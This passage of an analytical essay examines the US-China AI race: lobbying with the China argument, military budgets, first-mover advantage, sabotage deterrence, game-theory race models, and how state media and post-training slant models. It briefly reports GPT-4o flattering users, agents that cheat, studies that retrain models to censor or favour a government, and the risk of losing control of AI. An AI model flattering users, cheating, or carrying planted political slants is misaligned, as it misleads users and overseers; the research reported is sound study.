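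The China argument was part of the campaign, but there is little evidence that it decided the outcome. Both houses passed the bill despite it. Newsom didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also praised California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he wanted to keep a large local industry happy. A year later he signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

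The race argument was more prominent in Congress. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without the ban (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), and a group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message. But in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Republican governors and campaigners for children's safety had objected to it, and concerns like theirs outweighed the race argument even in a Congress that was hawkish on China.

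Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Companies would want this even if China had no AI industry, because following one set of rules is cheaper than following fifty. California and New York have kept their laws, and CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) describes the conflict between state and federal policy as unresolved.

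### The testing order of 2026

In May 2026, Trump called off an executive order that would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. He publicly gave the race with China as his reason. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to object. Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into a licensing system and slow releases. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order.

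Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial reason to object as well as a patriotic one. We can't tell which argument persuaded Trump, who also said there were "certain aspects" of the order he didn't like.

Trump signed a new version of the AI executive order on June 2, twelve days after dropping the first. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period fell from 90 days to 30, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two drafts nearly identical. The lobbying therefore seems to have shortened the government's time for voluntary testing by up to 60 days per model, but it didn't stop the policy.

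Even if the race is real, it was a weak argument against government testing here, because a company can keep training its next model while the government tests the previous one.

### Military budgets

The Pentagon's requests for AI spending rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had called for a five-fold increase and presented China as the main reason. The 2024 request was less than half of what a five-fold increase would have produced.

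Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Wang ran Scale AI, a data company that had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022. His claim can only have been true of government spending, because American private investment in AI in 2023 was more than eight times China's, by Stanford's count.

The war in Ukraine is a strong rival explanation for the growth in military AI spending, since armies saw there what cheap drones and fast image analysis could do. Later figures are hard to compare because officials have changed what they count as AI. For example, the Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but much of that pays for the drones and ships themselves.

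### A European decision

On February 11, 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI. The same day, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation," and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. She rejected the idea that Europe was too late, saying the AI race was far from over.

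The investment plan was fairly plainly a response to the idea of a race, but it is less clear whether the withdrawal was. The law had been stuck since 2022, and the Commission's official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement. Commission officials had also worried for years about Europe's slow productivity growth. They mostly feared falling behind economically, and the American lead worried them at least as much as the Chinese one. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues, 2026) argues that the United States, China and the European Union each tell a different story about AI, and that the resulting policies clash and make it harder to agree on common rules.

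### Who spread the idea, and what they had to gain

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, gives the most detailed history and is the basis for much of Transformer's article. The article traces the claim through advertisements, testimony, company filings and funding records, and adds interviews with China specialists. This method is good at showing who made an argument and what they wanted, but it can't show how a decision would have gone without that argument.

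The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found the same argument in debates that had little to do with AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, captured by a photographer, included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies." The institute also describes a 2021 letter in which twelve former security officials warned that new competition laws could hurt the United States in its rivalry with China. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by the big technology companies. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was getting tougher on its own technology giants, including Alibaba and Tencent, which makes it hard to argue that only the United States would impose competition law on its own companies.

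*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) groups by theme what witnesses and senators said at the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. It finds that industry witnesses linked American values to AI development with few restrictions, and that several senators then took up the idea. But senators had their own reasons to worry about China long before those hearings, so the order in which people spoke doesn't prove that the witnesses persuaded the senators.

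Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sets aside whether the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. He argues that giving up safety rules makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow companies down, and going faster makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the second, he cites research that generally finds environmental rules have only small effects on competitiveness. That evidence is useful, but AI companies release new products more often than car makers and power companies do, so a delay could hurt them more.

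People who worry about AI safety also helped make the case for a race. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds work on global catastrophic risks. It paid for research at RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where several people who designed the chip controls had worked, and it funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation also supports critics of the race as the main funder of the publication Transformer, according to a disclosure in one of its articles.

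Chinese state media have an interest in making American fears look foolish, and they sometimes have real examples to use. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) recounts how the investor Kevin O'Leary claimed on Fox News that Chinese money was funding opponents of data centers in Utah, and how the network later apologized on air. Local people have their own reasons to dislike a large data center, such as noise and electricity bills.

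### What the public thinks

In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether talk of a race changes people's minds. Everyone read that an AI arms race with China was beginning, and some then read one of three further messages: a call to stay ahead of China, a warning about the dangers of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. The call to stay ahead made little difference. The warning caused a 27% drop in average agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

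This suggests that people's opinions on the subject weren't firm and that a good argument against racing could change them. But every participant got a version that included the arms race, so the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects opinion by itself. It also took place before ChatGPT was released, and people who have now heard about the race for years may be harder to sway in either direction.

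More recent polls find that Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want rules on it. In the spring of 2025, Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Schmidt that wants the United States to win the technology competition with China. About four in five adults said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. About the same share wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while about one in ten preferred faster development.

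Republicans, whose leaders have used the race argument most often against regulation, hold similar views. Kahn cites a May 2026 poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the poll, campaigns for stricter rules, and most people will agree to "testing" when a question includes no downside. It would be more useful to ask people how many months of the American lead they would give up for a given safety rule.

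### Whether the decisions were right anyway

Defenders of these policies reply that the rivalry is real and that the government would have been negligent to ignore it. At a 2026 House hearing described in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Representative John Moolenaar asked why China was "so desperate" to get American-designed chips, and answered that AI was already changing how countries fight wars. Whatever lobbyists say, China's army does want AI, and its government has said for years that it wants to lead.

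This reply is strongest for the chip controls. Even if Beijing has no plan to reach AGI first, the United States has good reason not to sell its main military rival the best hardware for codebreaking or weapons design. Belief in a race mattered more for how far the controls went. A government worried only about the Chinese army might have allowed more sales to civilian companies, but Washington kept tightening the controls for most of the next two years, as a government that wanted the largest possible lead would.

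The reply is much weaker when applied to the campaigns against safety rules. To show that a rule would help China, its opponents would need to estimate how many weeks it would delay American developers and compare that delay with the American lead. In the public arguments over SB 1047, the ban on state laws and the testing order, they mostly did neither. None of these measures would, on its face, have halted frontier training.

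Treating AI as a race can also harm people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its action plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan's opening line about a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, but American officials would rarely see this kind of harm.

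A government could guard against another missile gap by writing down in advance what evidence would change its mind. The Manhattan Project had no rule for what to do if Germany turned out not to be building a bomb. The chip controls set no conditions that China could meet to have them lifted. The House bill's ban on Blackwell sales does have a minimum term of two years, after which Congress would have an occasion to review whether the reasons for the ban still held.

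## Would being first bring lasting power, and what does racing cost in safety?

Most arguments for racing to superintelligence assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a lead in technology and other strengths big enough to bring "complete world domination."

An analysis by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis separates four claims that people who favor racing often make together: that a lasting advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States could get it soon, and that trying to get it is the best policy even after rivals react. Someone could accept the first two and still oppose a race.

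### How a small lead could become decisive

A lead of a few months could matter far more once AI does most AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI makes research ten times as fast. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes five years of progress at the old rate. The follower then speeds up too, but it remains five years behind by that measure. A 20-year gap, like the one Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War, would require research to run 40 times as fast.

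Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts in which more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Nobody has seen such a speed-up, so the survey shows that many experts take the idea seriously but not that it is right.

For a speed-up to bring lasting dominance, five things would have to happen:

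1. AI speeds up AI research enormously.
2. Rivals fail to steal or copy the results quickly.
3. The leader turns better AI into weapons or economic growth before rivals catch up.
4. Those weapons or that wealth overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent.
5. No rival sabotages or attacks the project first.

If each of the five had an independent 70% chance, the chance of all five happening would be about 17%. But they aren't independent, because a very fast leap would give rivals less time to copy, arm or attack. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a decisive military advantage would require such a leap, because other countries could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual.

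### Theft and copying

The Manhattan Project had tight security, but Soviet spies still obtained key information about the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak even with security like that at Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

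AI is easier to steal than a bomb in one respect, since a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product. But the thief still needs chips to run it. With a seventh of the leader's compute, a country could run about a seventh as many copies of the same model, which would matter a great deal if the copies were doing research. Theft would therefore narrow an American lead without removing it.

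Stronger security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman point out that intense surveillance could discourage talented researchers from joining, and that gathering a project in one place would make it easier to destroy.

Dan Wang doubts that American labs would gain a decisive advantage by reaching superintelligence first, because Chinese labs are so close. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Wang's argument that Chinese labs could probably follow soon after, leaving America without a monopoly unless its advantage were decisive immediately. Roggeveen replies that the order did matter for the atomic bomb, because the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany or Japan had built it first. He is less sure that coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

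The four years of American nuclear monopoly support Wang's argument. The United States had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, and they did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe. A supporter of racing could answer that the United States chose not to use its advantage fully, or that superintelligence would be more useful than 50 bombs.

### Turning better AI into power

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that a brilliant weapon design doesn't win a war until a country builds the weapon in large numbers and trains an army to use it. Even if AI worked out how to make drone swarms very effective, a country would still need factories, and people who disagree about costs and priorities would still have to make thousands of small decisions.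 Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to the country that uses AI to make its defense industry far more efficient, which depends at least as much on politics as on AI.

Software is the main exception, because a cyberattack doesn't need a factory. Fearon accepts that a country could gain a lot in the short run if its AI could find every weakness in its own systems while disabling an enemy's communications. He doesn't know whether that is realistic.

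Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues more broadly that countries become great powers mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and that inventing them first matters less. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and mass production across many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the 1980s, Japan led in several kinds of electronics but was slower than the United States to use computers in the rest of its economy, and it never overtook the American economy.

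If AI follows this pattern, a country could let others reach each milestone first and still end up ahead. Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to argue that when progress is gradual, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier.

Ding's theory may not favor China. In 2023 he found that China was considerably better at producing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy. This is evidence against Graylin's view that diffusion is China's strength, though China's large number of factory robots supports it.

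The theory rests on a few historical cases, all involving technologies that took decades to spread because people had to learn to use them. AI that could do an engineer's work might remove part of that delay. Being first would then matter more if the leader kept the technology to itself, but not if a rival published a similar model a few months later.

### Nuclear weapons

North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that could not have resisted a determined great power without a strong ally. Fearon uses North Korea to show that economic and military superiority gives little advantage over a country that can answer an invasion with a nuclear attack.

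To overcome this, AI would have to let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly every one the rival used. Fearon thinks neither is likely. A country striking first would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same moment, using thousands of parts that nobody could test together.

Destroying every weapon in a nuclear arsenal is hard even when each attack is very likely to succeed. A country that attacks 100 weapons, with a 99% chance of destroying each one, has only a 37% chance of destroying them all if the attempts are independent. To have a 95% chance of complete success, it would need to destroy each weapon with 99.95% reliability. The calculation doesn't apply to an attack that disables all the weapons at once, such as one on the system that sends launch orders. To guard against that, Fearon proposes isolating the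 system from outside networks and protecting messages with strong encryption and printed code tables. He also expects damage to communications to be temporary.

The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, or keeping missile submarines in a large lake where enemy ships can't reach them. A country facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs across the border. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, which governments have never stopped.

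Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can set such limits on superintelligence. They repeat a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. This is a fair objection to treating Fearon's argument as proof, but it gives no reason to expect superintelligence to succeed, and a government would need to be very sure of success before risking the loss of several cities.

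Even if Fearon is right, being first could bring a good deal of power. He accepts that AI might help a country seize territory that a nuclear rival doesn't consider vital, citing a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. His argument also does little to show that countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be safe. An American or Chinese lead could therefore be dangerous for Brazil even if it weren't decisive against the other superpower.

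Conquest is also hard in itself. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted.

### Sabotage and preventive war

If leaders in Beijing believed that America was months from permanent dominance, they would have a reason to attack before it succeeded. Leaders in Washington would have the same reason if they believed this of China. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the volume that includes Fearon's, emphasizes that the belief is what matters, even if the advantage would never have materialized.

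Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for a country that is racing. If spies can steal its work, rivals may keep up. If they can't, rivals may decide that only an attack on its data centers or chip factories will stop it. They might use a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation.

There are good reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely. Political leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the program, and starting a war with a nuclear power would be extremely risky. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States develop superintelligence first, then steal the research and put it to better use. Rendall and colleagues accept most of these doubts but think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also point out that a race would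 add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Sarah Kreps, who wrote another chapter of the volume, worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer because it would end that uncertainty sooner. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in the next chapter that speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on openness, which a government that fears sabotage has strong reason to avoid.

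Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage can create stability. *Superintelligence Strategy*, their 2025 paper, compares this threat to mutual assured destruction, under which neither side launches nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country knows that its rivals could wreck any project that came close to giving it sole control of superintelligence. Hatz explains that this shared vulnerability is supposed to deter countries from trying.

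Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has examined what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence. Timing is one weakness, because a country can retaliate for a nuclear strike after it happens but would have to sabotage an AI project before it succeeded. Nobody knows how to recognize the last safe moment to act. The target may also be hard to find, because a large training run would use only a small part of either country's chips. The developer could move the work or keep backups.

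Another problem with covert sabotage is that a developer whose training run fails may not know whether the cause was an attack or a mistake, so it could retaliate against an innocent rival or fail to retaliate at all. The proposal is probably more useful as a warning about how a race could go than as a plan for keeping the peace, since governments may well sabotage each other's AI even if they never adopt it as a strategy.

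### How competition reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race in which *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how many precautions each team would take. It uses five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which the model picks at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
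- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When it is low, a weak team can win by being reckless.
- *s* is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team dislikes losing. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

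In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors think this resembles real AI research, because people know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If a team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so each extra chance of winning gains it *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now faces an extra *ε* risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

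*s* × *e* / *μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, *s* is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, *s* is 1/5 and the chance is 80%. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it worries less about what would happen if it did, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

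Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster drops to zero. With five teams, it drops to 60%.

### Why knowing a rival's position can raise the danger

In this model, a race is usually more dangerous when everyone knows where everyone else stands, though people often assume the opposite. The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

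| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ* and takes precautions *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *Δ*, and winning would then be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*). The second team stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which happens at:

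*s* = *Δ* / *e*

At maximum enmity, the leader can't raise its precautions above *Δ*, its lead over the second team, without risking being passed. With two teams and *μ* equal to 1, *Δ* is below 0.3 about half the time, so the leader often takes less than 30% of full precautions.

AI companies learn a lot about each other from public benchmarks, although the best models often stay private for months. But Armstrong and colleagues' model isn't a good argument for secrecy, because it leaves out agreements between teams, and they note that secrecy can make these harder to reach. Governments need to know something about each other before they can trust a promise to slow down.

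The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but customers may prefer a reliable product, and a developer may work faster with AI agents that don't cheat. Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for AI, and reasonable-looking values in the table give a chance of disaster anywhere from zero to 83%. We can therefore use the model to see which changes make a race more dangerous, but we can't use it to estimate how dangerous the current race is.

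### When one belief changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them could catch a rabbit alone.

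A race to AGI could be either, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *D* because of the added danger (the paper uses a different letter). A careful country facing an accelerating one gets AGI first with probability *x*.

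Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If both countries are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 8 − *D* and the careful country expects 4 − *D*. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − *D*. The payoffs below list the United States first.

When both governments think the danger is small (*D* = 1), they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

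| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **United States accelerates** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

The United States and China each get more by accelerating, whatever the other does. So both accelerate and get a payoff of 5, although each would have got 6 if neither had accelerated.

If both come to believe that the danger is larger (*D* = 3), the game becomes a stag hunt:

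| | China is careful | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **United States accelerates** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now neither country wants to accelerate if the other is careful. The change happens when *D* exceeds (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*), which is 2 in this example. A smaller prize for being first would have the same effect as a larger danger.

A stag hunt can still end badly, because each country will accelerate if it expects the other to. With *D* at 3, a government does better by being careful only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If *D* rises to 6, the government needs to be only one-third sure. Greater fear therefore makes cooperation possible with weaker inspections, but only if both sides share it. If China still thinks *D* is 1, it will accelerate, and an American government that knows this will accelerate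 too.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think competition over AI already looks more like a stag hunt. Many people can use the same open model at once, and both countries would gain from trade and from avoiding accidents. This describes commercial AI well. But two countries can't both have a decisive military advantage, so whether the stag hunt applies depends partly on whether AI could provide one.

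Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game in which AGI might arrive in any round. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Two governments that expect AGI next year will therefore find it harder to cooperate than two that expect it in 2045, even if they agree about the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous technology, and argues that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

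The basic game assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country gains no safety by holding back alone. Suppose instead that *D* is 3 when one accelerates and 6 when both do. A careful country facing an accelerating rival still expects 1, but it would now expect 0 if it accelerated too. Being careful is then the best choice whatever the rival does. Whether a country should slow down alone therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger.

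The model also assumes that both sides understand the game perfectly and that each acts as a single player. In reality, a country's president, military and competing companies may have different payoffs.

### Whether racing defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, a country that tries to get it first faces three dangers. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack. Progress could be too fast for safety methods to keep up, and the developer could lose control of a system stronger than any army. If the developer kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower everyone else at home, including an elected government.

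This argument is strong against someone who expects superintelligence to be decisive and thinks the United States can safely win. It is much weaker against someone who wants a modest lead in chips or commercial AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a general technological lead doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

The case for restraint also depends on being able to check what the other side is doing, as their own example shows. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, while holding back leaves a 20% chance that China builds it. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. An agreement changes this choice only if it lowers the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

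Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking whether a country is pursuing superintelligence, because such a project would need enormous data centers that satellites could see. That view was reasonable in 2024 but looks weaker now, because most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train, according to Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. A superintelligence project might still need much more. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that smaller or scattered training runs would make checking harder.

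In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" for the United States. It could lose the race, start a war or lose control of AI altogether. They think the third is the worst because it could threaten everyone's survival, and scholars of international relations have little experience with it. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it. It might also push governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

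Another problem can arise even if nobody is reckless. If several developers independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. With five developers that each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. The problem would be smaller if they shared their evidence or needed approval from the same regulator.

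Rendall and colleagues don't claim that any of this is certain, and they don't think China is clearly racing to superintelligence yet. Their argument doesn't require a high probability of disaster, since even a small chance of human extinction would be very bad. But a government can't use the argument to decide how much to slow down, because that depends on how much each month of delay would reduce the risk.

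### The case for a clear leader

Supporters of American leadership can also use the safety model. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety is *Δ*/*e*, so a leader twice as far ahead can take twice as many precautions, while evenly matched rivals take almost none. This is Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead in mathematical form. Hatz reports that a later model by Stafford and colleagues also finds closely matched competitors particularly dangerous. These results are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that helping China catch up would make the world safer.

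But *Δ* is the gap between the leader and its nearest rival, which may be another American company. If Anthropic and OpenAI are a month apart, pushing Chinese labs from six months behind to twelve gives neither company more room for safety. Common rules for American companies, which Amodei wants, would make a larger lead over China more useful.

How a country gets its lead also affects its safety. If export controls widen *Δ* from 0.2 to 0.4 but also make the rival more hostile, so that *e* rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 50%. Controls that widened the lead without adding much hostility would make the leader safer, and shared safety research might reduce hostility without changing the lead. Nobody has good enough data to say whether export controls have had a larger effect on the lead or on hostility since 2022.

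A large lead would give the leader more time to be careful, but it could also raise the risk of preventive war, because a follower that expected to lose for good would have more reason to attack. The safety model leaves out this risk.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for the dangers no matter who is ahead. They want it to put avoiding disaster before winning by making its AI systems harder to disrupt and developing defenses against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. These measures would give the government less to fear from coming second, but they wouldn't stop an American company from losing control of its own model.

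## How a country's values get into an AI product

People who want the United States to lead in AI often argue that the leader's values will spread with its products. A chatbot can reflect a country's values in:

- which facts it states, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989
- which questions it refuses to answer
- whose side it takes in a dispute, such as whether it calls Taiwan a country or a Chinese province
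- what it treats as normal when nobody has mentioned politics, such as whether adult children should live with their parents
- what its maker may do with the things users type

A country's values can enter an AI product through a government, a company, the language of the training text or the users, and each source calls for a different remedy. A buyer can avoid a filter in a company's app by running the model somewhere else, but that doesn't remove a slant that came from the training text.

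### Training text

A model learns from what people write, so a government that controls what people write can influence a model without contacting its developer. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of training text from the web. It used about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. Over 3.1 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with these articles. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding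 those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

To test how such text affects a model, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on more of it. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original said yes, while the retrained model said no and cited the "people's democracy." Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, though by less. Part of the effect may therefore come from the language itself, but China censors ordinary websites too, so the effects of language and government influence are hard to separate.

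State media can also influence American products. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered questions about Chinese politics more favorably in Chinese than in English. Beijing doesn't regulate OpenAI, so any influence it had on the model must have come through the text it was trained on. The difference may also arise because people who write in Chinese think better of China, and Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone.

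Censorship also affects a model by keeping material out of its training data. China blocks Wikipedia, and many Chinese developers use the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike instead. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) describes research in which a program that learned word associations from Baidu Baike formed weaker links to democracy and freedom.

American models also have slants. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the internal activity of small models from different companies. They found a pattern tied to Communist Party positions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and one tied to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great, in Meta's Llama 3.1. Strengthening the Llama pattern made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect. Adjusting the Qwen pattern turned censorship on and off.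 Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, but their method doesn't require specifying in advance which differences to look for. It doesn't show whether a pattern came from the training text or from post-training.

### Post-training and company principles

A company has the most control over a model's values during post-training, when a small number of examples can change how the model answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and 30 questions about Taiwan with official-sounding answers. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely changed.

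Models usually retain information that they have been trained not to give. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) suppressed the internal signal for political sensitivity in four small models, three of them Chinese. Three of the four then answered accurately, while the other described the wrong historical events. The tests were small, but they suggest that post-training mostly changes how a model uses the information it has.

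Some American companies publish the principles they use in post-training. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of businesses that build on the model, then the user's. Under the spec, the model should be objective by default and describe the main views on a disputed question fairly, without giving weak evidence the same weight as strong evidence. Anthropic's first constitution, published in 2023, included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should behave like a professional who serves people of all political views, which includes using neutral terms and usually keeping its opinions on hot-button issues to itself. This version also forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power.

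These documents contain value judgments, since somebody has to decide which questions are disputed and which powers are illegitimate. Publishing them lets outsiders check a model against them, but doesn't prove the model complies. The companies can also rewrite them whenever they like.

Users have some influence at this stage because companies train on their ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people too much. The company said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

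### China's rules and tests

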